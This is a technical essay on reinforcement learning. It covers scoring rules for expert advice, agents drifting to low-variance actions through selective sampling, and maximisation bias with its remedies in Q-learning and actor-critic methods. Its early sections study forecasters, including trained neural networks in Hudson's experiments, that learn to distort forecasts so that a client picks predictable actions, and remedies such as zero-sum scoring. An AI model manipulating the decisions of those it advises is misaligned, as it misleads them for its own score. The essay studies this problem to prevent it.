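Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, asked what a client can learn from an expert who recommends one action and forecasts its outcome. They proved that a score which never rewards a bad recommendation can give a strict incentive for honesty only about the recommended action's expected payoff, not about the variance or the probability of a particular outcome. A bonus for accuracy about those would again draw the expert toward actions with predictable outcomes. In their example, the best action leads to any of $m$ outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action always leads to the same one. A standard quadratic score averages $1/m$ for an honest forecast of the best action and 1 for the bad one.

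They also showed that every suitable score amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's payoff. Each further share costs more, so the expert buys until the next share costs as much as it expects a share to pay, and the size of the purchase reveals that expectation. Chen and Kash's rule, for example, sells the expert $2U$ shares at a total price of $U^2$. An expert who recommends B buys 3 shares for 2.25 and expects them to pay 4.5, a profit of 2.25. With A, it buys 2 shares for 1 and expects them to pay 2, a profit of only 1, so it recommends B. The expert must not be able to sell shares short, because it would then profit from the client's failure.

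This solution leaves the expert's influence intact but makes it harmless. It requires a measurable payoff, and Hudson objects that people often struggle to put their preferences into numbers. This is not a problem in reinforcement learning, because the environment already produces a numerical reward.

### Giving every action a chance

A client can also restore honesty by sometimes taking the action that looks worse, but randomising alone is not enough. If the client takes the better-looking action 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, honest forecasts still have a higher expected squared error, at $0.9 \times 2.25 = 2.03$, than a forecast of 0.9 for B, at $0.1 \times 2.61 = 0.26$.

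The client must also divide each squared error by the probability with which it took that action. After the lie, the client takes B only one time in ten, so an error on B counts ten times as much. The expected deduction is then 2.61 for the lie and 2.25 for honesty. On average, each forecast counts as if the client were certain to test it, so the expert gains nothing by changing the client's choice.

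Chen and Kash showed that a strictly proper rule exists whenever every action has some chance of being chosen. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), Chen, Kash and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary in a decision market, where experts revise a shared forecast one after another. They compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly if any question might be graded and those less likely to be graded count for more.

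*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses the same division to score several learning agents. In the two-armed bandit, this division would also give an agent with correct estimates a weighted loss of 6.25 whichever arm it preferred.

The drawback is that the client must sometimes take an action it believes to be worse. The client can make the probability of doing so as small as it likes, but an error on an action with a one-in-a-thousand chance is then multiplied by a thousand. Hudson adds that a person may be unable to commit to a terrible action, however small the probability, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

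Decision markets also give experts a reason to lie that is unrelated to predictability. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company chooses between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only one-third. Each expert earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast, so if the last expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting solar's forecast. That gain depends only on the size of the correction, so it would be the same if solar were harder to predict.

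### Compensating an interested expert

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied experts who have a stake in the decision they advise on. For example, a mayor asks for a rain forecast before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The forecaster's total is then the proper score alone, which rewards honesty.

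The mayor has to know how much the forecaster gains from each decision. If the mayor knows each gain only to within a range of width $\delta$, the forecaster can still gain up to $2\delta$ by lying. The model also assumes that the mayor observes the weather whichever venue she chooses, whereas the consultant's client never learns how the other investment would have done.

The consultant has a stake in the decision because even an honest forecast leaves some error, which reduces the fee. A client who knew B's variance could offset this by adding 2.25 to the fee whenever it took B. Honest forecasts would then have an expected net deduction of 0, the same as the lie, so the consultant would have no reason to prefer either. But the client would have to know B's variance without knowing its mean.

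A client can sometimes choose well from dishonest reports. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an agent that reports its chance of success, earns a proper score for accuracy and also benefits if the client approves its plan. It proves that, if the benefit is not too large, the client's best approval rule makes some agents exaggerate, but that the client can allow for this. Suppose the client wants to approve plans with at least a 50 per cent chance of success, the penalty is the squared error, and approval is worth 0.09 on the same scale. The client should then require a report of at least 0.8. An agent with a true chance of 0.6 will exaggerate, because the extra penalty of $0.2^2 = 0.04$ is less than approval is worth. An agent with a true chance of 0.4 would face an extra penalty of 0.16, so it reports honestly and the client turns it down. To set the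 right threshold, the client has to know how much approval is worth to the agent.

### Competing experts

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more experts and pay each its own score minus the average score of the others. In the worked example, the client believes whichever forecast for an action is more favourable. Suppose both experts put B at 0.9. The client takes A, both experts' forecasts for A are exactly right, and each earns 0. If one expert switches to the honest forecast of 1.5 for B, the client takes B. The honest expert's expected error is 2.25 and the other's is 2.61, so on average the honest expert earns 0.36 and the other loses 0.36. The variance of 2.25 affects both equally and cancels, so neither expert has a reason to avoid B.

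Hudson proves that whenever no expert can gain by changing its own forecasts (an equilibrium), the client takes its preferred action and every expert is honest about that action. Among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones like this can achieve that. The proof assumes that every expert knows the true probabilities. Hudson leaves open the case where experts have different information, although experiments with networks that disagreed gave similar results.

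### Choosing a forecast and updating an estimate

In these models, the expert compares the expected pay from each possible report, taking into account how the report would affect the client's decision. An ordinary value-network update doesn't involve this comparison, because the agent has already acted.

Chen and Kash's correction makes the difference precise. Let $Q$ be the estimate for the action taken and $R$ the reward. The squared loss and the corrected loss have the same derivative:

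$$\frac{\partial}{\partial Q}(R-Q)^2 = \frac{\partial}{\partial Q}\big(Q^2 - 2QR\big) = 2(Q-R)$$

With correct estimates, the squared loss averages 0 on A, the steady action, and 2.25 on B, which has the higher average reward. The corrected loss averages −1 on A and −2.25 on B, so it is lower on B. Switching from the squared loss to the corrected loss would lead an expert who chose its reports to advise B instead of A, but a network makes exactly the same semi-gradient updates under either loss, including in longer tasks.

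The change would affect a program that computed the policy term. In the two-armed bandit with softmax choice and correct estimates, the derivative for the right arm's estimate would fall from about 1.23 to −0.20, so gradient descent would raise that estimate instead of lowering it.

Hudson's experiments deliberately included this kind of term. Neural networks forecast the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes, for a simulated client that chose by softmax. The training gradient ran through the effect of the forecasts on the client's choice. Without zero-sum scoring, the networks became the most accurate on the actions the client took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The client's payoff stopped improving at about that point. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and payoff kept rising.

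In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to manipulate the client and trained them further without the gradient through the client's choice, which reduced the manipulation. Zero-sum training against an identical copy had almost the same effect, since the two methods produce nearly identical gradients. Training against a copy that made different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and by more. The experiment supports the view that manipulation came from the gradient through the choice, and that updates that treat the data as given can undo it. Softmax choice helped because it gave every action some chance of being tested.

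Hudson lists four ways forecasters can learn to influence decisions without that gradient. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Selection, as in population-based training, might favour forecasters that make outcomes predictable. A model trained on historical data might generalise in an unintended way once its forecasts affect events. Finally, developers might train powerful models by some method other than gradient updates. A standard DQN does not do the first of these, because it never compares the losses that different estimates for the same action would bring.

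## How agents get stuck on low-variance actions through their own sampling

An agent can also settle on a low-variance action when nothing in its training favours predictable rewards. In the two-armed bandit with single-pull episodes, the left arm always pays 0 and the right arm pays 3.5 or −1.5 on a coin toss. Suppose the agent starts with the correct estimates of 0 for left and 1 for right, uses a step size of 0.1, and always pulls the arm with the higher estimate. Five losing tosses in a row lower the right arm's estimate from 1 to −0.02. The agent then pulls left in every later episode, so it never collects the rewards that would correct its estimate of the right arm.

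Any given five pulls have only a 1 in 32 chance of all losing, but the agent keeps pulling right until it loses five in a row, so this eventually happens. Good luck has no comparable effect, because after five wins in a row raise the estimate to about 2, the agent keeps pulling right and later rewards bring the estimate back down.

In the Boring Policy Trap, an agent gets stuck on a low-variance policy through its own sampling. Vivanti explains this by "implicit exploration", the chance that noise in the estimates makes an agent abandon its current policy. That chance is higher for noisy policies than for steady ones, so agents leave noisy policies more easily than they return to them. An agent that doesn't explore can return only through a "complementary error", in which unlucky rewards from the steady policy push its estimate below the noisy one's. If the steady policy always gives the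 same reward, its estimate settles at the true value and this error can't occur.

Vivanti and colleagues add that an agent can start in the trap. They reason that with random starting estimates, about half of all agents start out preferring the boring action and stay with it. The share is somewhat lower for the two arms, because an agent that initially overestimates the left arm pulls it and learns that it pays 0, then stays only if its estimate for the right arm is below 0. If both starting estimates come from the same distribution, symmetric around 0, three agents in eight begin in the trap.

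### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) described the same mechanism much earlier in a study of organisations, *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has once sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They showed that repeating whatever has worked can also produce the apparent aversion to risk and change that is common in people and firms, and that observers usually attribute to character. The learner stops trying options that look worse than they are, and risky and unfamiliar options are the most likely to be dropped this way. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, but it also makes the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

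*Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007) turned this into a formal theory, building on simulations March published in 1996. It shows that a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk may learn to prefer a sure thing to a gamble with the same mean and a symmetric distribution, even when following an optimal learning policy. The preference can reverse when the gamble is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot. For example, a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and loses 9 otherwise has a mean of 0, but after one try nine learners in ten will think it is better than a sure 0.

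Nor does the learner have to avoid an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that it is enough to sample the option less after a bad start. In his example, the rewards are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The learner takes $k$ samples, then $h$ more if their average is positive or $l$ more if it is not, and averages everything. The expected result is

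$$\mathbb{E}[\bar x] = -\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}$$

With $k = 2$, $h = 10$ and $l = 1$, this is −0.141 for a standard deviation of 1 and −0.705 for a standard deviation of 5. About 58 per cent of learners end up with a negative average in both cases.

The bias arises because the learner samples more after a good start than after a bad one, so later samples dilute the good start more. If the true mean reward is 0 and the first two rewards average 1, ten more samples bring the expected overall average down to 1/6. If the first two average −1, one more sample raises it only to −2/3. A learner that sampled more after a bad start would have the opposite bias.

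Denrell also proved the result for learners who update with a constant step size, as Q-learning usually does. For plain averages, the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. Bayesian learners, who weigh the evidence correctly, have no bias on average. But when rewards and prior beliefs are both normally distributed, most of them still end up with an estimate below the prior mean, because their small underestimates are balanced by the larger overestimates of a minority.

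### Two arms with the same mean

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) analyzes epsilon-greedy agents that estimate each action's value by averaging its past rewards. It proves that if a riskless action has the same mean reward as the risky ones, and no action has a higher mean, the probability that the agent chooses the riskless action approaches 1. Nobody designed the algorithm to avoid risk, and an agent indifferent to risk would choose equally among such actions.

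The theorem has three conditions:

- The exploration rate $\varepsilon_t$ falls to zero, but so slowly that its sum over all steps is infinite. The agent therefore never stops exploring completely.
- The best action has a constant reward, which the proof sets to 0. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices.
- The other actions have continuous, symmetric reward distributions. The result also holds for an action that pays 1 or −1 on a coin toss.

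The proof for two actions uses the running total of the risky action's rewards. When the total is positive, so is the average, so the agent prefers the risky action and the total changes on almost every step. When the total is negative, the agent prefers the safe action, and the total changes only when the agent picks the risky one at random, which happens with probability $\varepsilon_t/2$. The total is therefore a random walk that changes often while it is above zero and rarely while it is below.

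As time goes on, the walk's last crossing of zero lies further in the past. If that crossing was 10,000 time steps ago and the total has been positive ever since, the walk has taken nearly 10,000 steps without returning to zero. The probability that a symmetric walk starting at zero stays positive for $n$ steps is about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$, or 0.6 per cent here. The total is far more likely to stay negative, because the walk takes so few steps there. With an exploration rate of $1/t$, an agent that prefers the safe action from time step 100 to time step 10,000 tries the risky one only about 2.3 times, so in the long run the total is almost certainly negative.

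The average total is still zero, because every reward the agent collects has a mean of zero. A few agents have large positive totals and most have small negative ones, much like the beliefs of Denrell's Bayesian learners.

Haupt and Narayanan also ran simulations outside these conditions. When every action had some variance, the agents still chose the lower-variance actions more often, but not exclusively. They also report that agents strongly preferred the safe action when the risky one had a skewed, exponential reward distribution. The paper lists a safe reward of 10 and an exponential distribution of "rate 10", which would normally mean an average of 0.1, so this test is informative only if they meant an average of 10.

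### A better action that the agent neglects

Vivanti's claim concerns a noisy action with a higher mean. Haupt and Narayanan proved that the agent does find the better action in that case. Because the agent never stops exploring, it keeps sampling every action, and each action's average reward approaches its true mean. The probability of choosing an inferior action therefore falls to zero, no matter how steady its rewards are.

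Agents can take a very long time to learn to prefer a risky action with a higher mean reward. In one simulation from *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), the safe action gave a reward of 0, and the risky one gave a random reward between −1 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.1. A third action always gave −1. The exploration rate was $1/t$. Across 100 runs, the agents still chose the safe action more than half the time after 1,000 steps.

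The exploration schedule explains much of the delay. With three actions, the agent randomly picks the risky one about 2.5 times in the first 1,000 steps and 4.8 times in the first million. The risky action's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.64, so it takes about 40 of them to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.1, the size of the advantage. Collecting 40 through random choices alone would take about $10^{52}$ steps. But a lucky reward can lift the average above 0 much sooner, and the agent then chooses the action regularly and learns its value quickly.

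Haupt and Narayanan are concerned that a lender's algorithm could turn down applicants with more variable credit histories even if those applicants are more likely to repay, and that a store's recommendation algorithm could favour established products because it measures their quality more precisely. They also show that two changes to the estimates can, under certain conditions, remove the preference between actions with equal mean rewards.

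### Estimates that never settle

A plain average gives each new reward less weight as the number of rewards grows. Q-learning often uses a constant step size instead, so its estimates keep moving however long it trains. For the two arms with single-pull episodes, the right arm's estimate has a long-run mean of 1 and a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}}$$

With a step size of 0.1 and normally distributed rewards, the standard deviation of the right arm's estimate is 0.57, and the estimate is below 0 after 4 per cent of right pulls. Suppose the agent makes 10 per cent of its pulls at random. While the estimate is below 0, the agent prefers the left arm and pulls right only one time in twenty, so each low estimate lasts for 20 pulls on average, compared with 1.05 for a high one. The agent therefore prefers the left arm 45 per cent of the time. Averaged over time, its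 estimate for the right arm is 0.48, less than half the true mean, even though each update is correct on average.

The same calculation for other settings gives the share of time that the agent prefers the left arm:

| Step size | Agent sees both arms' rewards | 10% random pulls | 1% random pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 45% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 11% | 56% |
| 0.02 | below 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.7% |

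Noise in the estimate alone explains the second column, and selective sampling explains the increase in the other two. *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* likewise predicts that people take more risks when they learn what the rejected option would have yielded.

With a constant step size, reducing exploration toward zero makes the agent prefer the worse arm almost all the time. Haupt and Narayanan's guarantee for strictly better actions doesn't apply here because it depends on estimates that keep getting more accurate. A smaller step size helps a lot but slows learning, the trade-off Denrell and March described.

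With a constant step size, lucky outcomes can also make an agent prefer a bad policy. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) describes an agent that used a step size of 0.01 in Space Traders, a small test problem with several objectives. Around episodes 8,000 to 10,000, lucky outcomes raised one policy's estimate above a threshold, and the agent wrongly treated that policy as the best. In a trial with a gradually shrinking step size, the agent settled on the policy it was meant to find.

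### Vivanti's single agent and the grid of variances

In Vivanti's bandit the pulls go on forever, so the target for each update includes the discounted value of the best arm. While the agent prefers the right arm, its update becomes

$$Q_R \leftarrow \big(1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\big)\,Q_R + \alpha R$$

An unusual reward now affects the estimate for much longer. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, only 1 per cent of an error disappears with each pull, compared with 10 per cent when each pull ends the episode. The estimate has a long-run mean of $\mu/(1-\gamma)$ and a standard deviation of

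$$\frac{\alpha\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\big(1-\alpha(1-\gamma)\big)^2}}$$

Vivanti and colleagues plotted the estimates of one agent with these settings and no exploration. The left and right arms had means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 7. By the formula, the right arm's estimate varies around 10 with a standard deviation of about 5, so it will sometimes fall below the left arm's estimate of 0. In the plot, the agent switched to the left arm at episode 40 and returned to the right arm at episode 320. Such an early switch was unusual, because by episode 40 the standard deviation around the starting value has reached only 3.7, so 0 is still 2.7 standard deviations away.

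The plotted agent stayed on the left arm for 280 episodes, which fits the calculation well. A single reward typically moves the right arm's estimate by 0.7, so when that estimate first falls below 0, it lands at about −0.4 on average. It stays there while the agent pulls left. The left arm's estimate varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.35 and takes roughly 300 episodes on average to fall below −0.4.

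In a larger test, Vivanti and colleagues ran 50 agents for 10,000 episodes at each of many combinations of the two standard deviations, with the same means, step size and discount factor. They counted how many agents chose the right arm in the last episode. When the arms were about equally noisy, all the agents chose right. When the left arm was much steadier, most chose left. The results were mixed in between.

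The formula predicts this pattern for agents that don't explore. If the left arm has no variance, an agent gets stuck there the first time the right arm's estimate falls below 0. With a standard deviation of 7 on the right arm, that takes roughly 1,200 episodes on average, so nearly every agent is stuck by episode 10,000. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the right arm's estimate would have to fall 5.6 standard deviations below its mean, so hardly any agent would get stuck. If both arms are very noisy, the left arm's estimate varies so much that it soon falls below the right arm's, and the agent returns to the right arm.

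### The Broken-Armed Bandit

Vivanti and colleagues call their task the Broken-Armed Bandit because the left arm always gives a reward of 0. The 100 agents whose loss they compared by arm all began by pulling the right arm, but all of them eventually switched to the left and never recovered. Vivanti concluded in 2021 that Q-learning cannot solve some bandit problems without help.

The printed update rule does not produce this result. With a step size of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.95, the formula above gives the right arm's estimate a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, so 0 is more than 11 standard deviations below the mean. If the left arm's estimate stayed at its starting value of 0, no agent would ever switch.

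These agents did explore, and exploration makes it easy for them to switch to the left arm because it raises that arm's estimate. The estimate starts at 0, and each exploratory left pull moves it toward 19, the value of pulling left once and right from then on. After 60 such pulls it is about 18. The agent then switches if the right arm's estimate falls about 1 or 2 below its mean, which is well within its normal range.

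It would not stay there, however. Once the agent prefers the left arm, that arm's target depends on its own estimate, and the update becomes

$$Q_L \leftarrow 0.95\,Q_L + 0.05\,(0 + 0.95\,Q_L) = 0.9975\,Q_L$$

Every left pull lowers the left arm's estimate by 0.25 per cent, or about 0.05 when it is near 19. The agent switches to the left arm as soon as the right arm's estimate falls below the left arm's. A single reward typically moves the right arm's estimate by only 0.125, so the gap between the two is usually below 0.1. Two or three left pulls normally close it, and even a gap of 1 would close after 22. The left arm's estimate eventually falls below any positive number, so permanent lock-in requires a negative estimate for the right arm.

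As exploration fades, the printed rule should even favour the right arm. The agent then pulls the left arm only when that arm has the higher estimate, and each pull lowers that estimate. Because the left arm's estimate can no longer rise, the agent can switch back to it only when the right arm's estimate reaches a new low. These switches should become rarer over time, but in the published curves all the agents move to the left arm permanently.

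One possible explanation is that the simulation left the next-state estimate out of the target. The right arm's estimate would then vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and once it had settled there, it would first fall below 0 after roughly 800 pulls on average. The left arm's estimate would stay at exactly 0, so an agent that had stopped exploring would not return to the right arm. This would reproduce the published result, but it contradicts the printed discount factor and starting values, so it is only a guess. Vivanti and colleagues link to the experiment's code, and its update line would show whether the guess is right.

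Even if the curves are right, they would not show that Q-learning in general cannot solve the problem. The standard guarantee that its estimates converge requires the step size to shrink and the agent to keep trying every action. These agents had a constant step size and an exploration "decay rate" of 0.001. If that means exploration starts at 1 and shrinks by 0.1 per cent after each pull, an agent makes about 1,000 random pulls in total. After pull 10,000, the expected number of further random pulls of the right arm is only 0.02.

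### Which mechanism the simulations support

The single-agent run and the grid support the Boring Policy Trap. Selective sampling explains when agents get stuck, how long they stay stuck and why the left arm's variance matters. The Manipulative Consultant could not have contributed, because these agents had no network trained on the loss.

The effect of the step size also distinguishes the two mechanisms. Vivanti and colleagues note that with a smaller step size, agents would fail only if the arms differed more in variance or less in mean. This is what selective sampling would produce, because smaller steps keep the estimate closer to its true value. If the loss itself pushed the right arm's estimate down, smaller steps would slow the decline but not prevent it. In the earlier softmax example, the policy term's derivative at the correct estimates is 1.23 for any step size.

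The trap may be weaker in a DQN than in these tabular agents. After five unlucky pulls, the DQN's replay buffer still holds many earlier pulls of the right arm, with an average reward near 1. Training on them can raise the estimate again even while the agent pulls only left. Once newer transitions have replaced them, an agent that no longer explores has no data to correct a low estimate.

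## How reward noise raises or lowers value estimates

Selective sampling makes agents favour steady actions, but noise can also push them toward variable ones. The Q-learning target contains the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher of the two is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. This error has the name maximisation bias. For estimates that are each correct on average,

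$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s,a)\big] \;\geq\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The bias raises the estimates of actions that lead to a choice between noisy options. The two-armed bandit with single pulls has no next state, so the bias does not arise there.

### A losing action that looks good

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give an example in their textbook. Every episode starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left gives no reward and leads to state B, which has many actions. Each of these ends the episode with a random reward of mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left therefore has an expected return of −0.1, and an agent that makes 10 per cent of its moves at random should go left 5 per cent of the time. Q-learning at first goes left much more often than right. Even late in training, with a constant step size of 0.1, it goes left about five percentage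 points too often.

Suppose B has eight actions with normally distributed rewards and the agent has tried each once. The highest of the eight rewards averages 1.32, so going left looks far better than going right. If the agent averages $n$ rewards per action, the highest estimate is about $1.42/\sqrt{n} - 0.1$, which stays above 0 until the agent has tried every action about 200 times. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimates never settle. If the agent updated all eight estimates equally often, the highest would average about 0.23 however long it trained. In practice the bias is smaller, because the agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, and the rewards that follow bring that estimate down.

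*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how large the error can get in a simulation of roulette. The player can choose among 170 bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, or leave the table for a reward of zero. Every bet leads back to the same state, and the discount factor is 0.95, so the best policy is to leave at once. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning with an averaging step size of $1/n$ valued every bet at between 22.63 and 22.67 dollars. A step size that shrank more slowly reduced this to about 9.60 dollars. Averaging corrects the values slowly because 95 per cent of any error that the bets share is carried into the next target, and more than half of such an error remains after 100,000 updates.

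The payoff from a bet on a single number varies far more than the payoff from a bet on red, but the estimates were almost the same for both. The target for every bet contains the same inflated maximum, so the bias favoured playing over leaving but did not favour the riskiest bets.

Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two tables that learn from different parts of the agent's experience. To update table A, the agent finds the action that A rates highest in the next state, then uses table B's estimate of that action in the target:

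$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma\, Q^B\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')\big) - Q^A(s,a)\Big)$$

Estimator A picks the next action, and estimator B, trained on separate rewards, supplies its value. Lucky rewards that raised A's estimate did not affect B's, so the upward bias disappears. A smaller downward bias can replace it because A sometimes picks the worse action. If the next state's two actions are worth 1 and 0, and A picks the wrong one a tenth of the time, the value in the target averages 0.9 instead of 1.

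In the roulette game, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not noticeably underestimate them. Van Hasselt also tested both methods on a small grid where each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability and reaching the goal always gave 5. Double Q-learning collected much more reward per step, although its value estimates were hardly more accurate, which is possible because an agent can act well on wrong estimates if they rank the actions correctly.

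### When overestimation helps

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, adapted Sutton and Barto's example to show that overestimation can help as well as hurt. They gave state B eight actions whose rewards varied uniformly by up to 1 around a mean of either −0.1 or +0.1. With the negative mean, Double Q-learning found the best policy first and Q-learning last. With the positive mean, going left to B was the better action, and Q-learning learned fastest because its inflated estimates led it there, while Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy.

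Maxmin Q-learning keeps $N$ tables and takes the lowest of the $N$ estimates for each action before finding the best action, so more tables mean lower estimates. *Maxmin Q-learning: Controlling the Estimation Bias of Q-learning* derives the average bias for the case where all actions are equally good and each estimate's error is uniform between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. With eight actions and no discounting, the bias is $+0.78\tau$ with one table, $+0.13\tau$ with three and $-0.06\tau$ with four. The designer can choose the direction of the error, but the right number of tables depends on the number of actions, and the best direction depends on whether the noisy region is worth visiting.

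Lan and colleagues also added noise to Mountain Car, where the agent receives −1 per step until a car reaches the top of a hill. All the methods performed about equally well when there was little noise. With a lot of noise, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps and Double Q-learning sometimes took more than 400 steps, while the new method was much more stable.

### The lower of two critics

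Actor-critic methods for robot control don't explicitly maximize over actions, because the actions are continuous. The actor still learns to choose actions the critic rates highly, including those it overrates. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) measured clear overestimation in two simulated walking and hopping tasks. The rewards were deterministic, so the errors came from the networks and the training process rather than reward noise.

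Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and puts the lower estimate in the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big)$$

SAC does the same, and *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes this as the most widely used countermeasure to overestimation. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them:

$$\min(Q_1, Q_2) = \frac{Q_1+Q_2}{2} - \frac{|Q_1-Q_2|}{2}$$

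If the two estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$, and the average size of the gap is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$. The expected minimum is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min(Q_1,Q_2)\big] = m - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx m - 0.56\,s$$

An appendix to *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives the same gap but prints $\pi$ where $\sqrt{\pi}$ belongs.

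The deduction grows with the disagreement between the critics, so the target is relatively higher for states whose value they agree on. Fujimoto and colleagues expected this to produce "a preference for states with low-variance value estimates", which they considered a benefit because it makes policy updates safer. They also argued that underestimation does less damage than overestimation, because the actor avoids underrated actions and errors in their values spread less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches this, but warns that underestimation may slow the policy's improvement.

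Subtracting a fixed amount from value estimates can substantially lower an agent's score. *Learning Pessimism* replaced the fixed deduction with one adjusted during training to cancel the measured bias. On 12 control tasks with camera images, the average score at 1.5 million frames rose from 545 to 620. The paper attributes the lower score to a critic that underestimated values so much that the agent explored too little.

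### When reward noise makes critics disagree

The variance of an estimate falls as the agent collects more rewards, even though the variance of the reward stays the same. Suppose the right arm's rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2.5, and two critics each estimate its value by averaging half of the $n$ rewards collected so far. Each estimate then has a standard deviation of $s = 2.5\sqrt{2/n}$. With two rewards, the average deduction is 1.41, which is more than the right arm's advantage over the left. It falls to 0.20 with 100 rewards and 0.02 with 10,000. More data therefore removes the preference for the steady arm, as long as the agent keeps trying the noisy one.

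With a constant step size, more data doesn't reduce the deduction. If the critics are trained on different rewards with a step size of 0.1, each estimate keeps a standard deviation of 0.57, so the deduction stays at about 0.32.

TD3's critics, however, train on the same transitions toward the same target $y$. If they were tables, their difference would change with each update as follows:

$$Q_1 - Q_2 \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,(Q_1 - Q_2)$$

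TD3 updates both of its value estimates with the same noisy reward, so the noise cancels out of the difference between them. Both estimates still move with the noise, but they move together, and taking the minimum lowers the value estimate less and less. Reward noise can increase this deduction only if the two neural networks respond differently to the same noisy batch, which can happen when their starting weights differ. The networks can also disagree for reasons unrelated to noise, such as a lack of data on an action. A low-variance policy in a TD3 agent is therefore weak evidence that reward variance caused the agent to learn it.

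### Pessimism scaled by randomness

A recent algorithm makes the deduction depend on randomness directly. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses a single critic with two outputs, the mean $\mu$ of the one-step target and its standard deviation $\sigma$. The algorithm, STAC, builds on SAC. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, its target is

$$y = r + \gamma\big(\mu(s',a') - \beta\,\sigma(s',a')\big)$$

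and the critic minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\log \sigma^2(s,a) + \frac{(y-\mu(s,a))^2}{\sigma^2(s,a)}\right)$$

This loss is lowest when $\mu$ is the mean target and $\sigma^2$ is the target's variance, which is the loss floor. The actor then maximises $\mu - \beta\sigma$, so the variance that an ordinary critic's update ignores directly affects a STAC agent's behaviour. In the two-armed bandit, the left arm scores 0 and the right arm scores $1 - 2.5\beta$, so the agent prefers the left arm when $\beta$ is above 0.4, even with perfect estimates and unlimited data.

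The penalty also accumulates over steps. With endless pulls and a discount factor of 0.95, always pulling right is worth 20. STAC subtracts $2.5\beta$ at each step, for a discounted total of $50\beta$. The standard deviation of the full return is only about 8, because good and bad rewards partly cancel over time, so penalising it with the same coefficient would subtract about $8\beta$.

Özalp aimed to prevent overestimation, and risk aversion was a by-product. The paper proves a bound on overestimation that grows with the critic's variance, assuming that the agent maximises over random draws from the critic's predicted distribution. An agent that instead maximises over accurate means has no maximisation bias, however random its rewards are. Özalp's practical argument is more persuasive. As the actor exploits small errors in the critic, the targets keep shifting, so the critic predicts a larger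 $\sigma$ even where the environment is deterministic.

The experiments covered nine control tasks, three of them with random environments. In two of these a robot walks over randomly generated ground, and in the third a spacecraft lands in strong wind and turbulence. The final scores depended heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Walker, easier ground | Walker, harder ground | Lander in wind |
|---|---|---|---|
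| 0 | 172 | 62 | 266 |
| 0.125 | 125 | 119 | 264 |
| 0.25 | 263 | 43 | 157 |
| 0.375 | 308 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 305 | −60 | −78 |

Özalp suggests that pessimism helps on the easier ground because most of the measured uncertainty there comes from the critic's own errors, but discourages exploration on the harder ground because most of the uncertainty there comes from the environment. The lander's scores fit this explanation, but no test changed the wind's strength on the same task. Strong pessimism also nearly halved the score on a simulated running task with no environmental noise.

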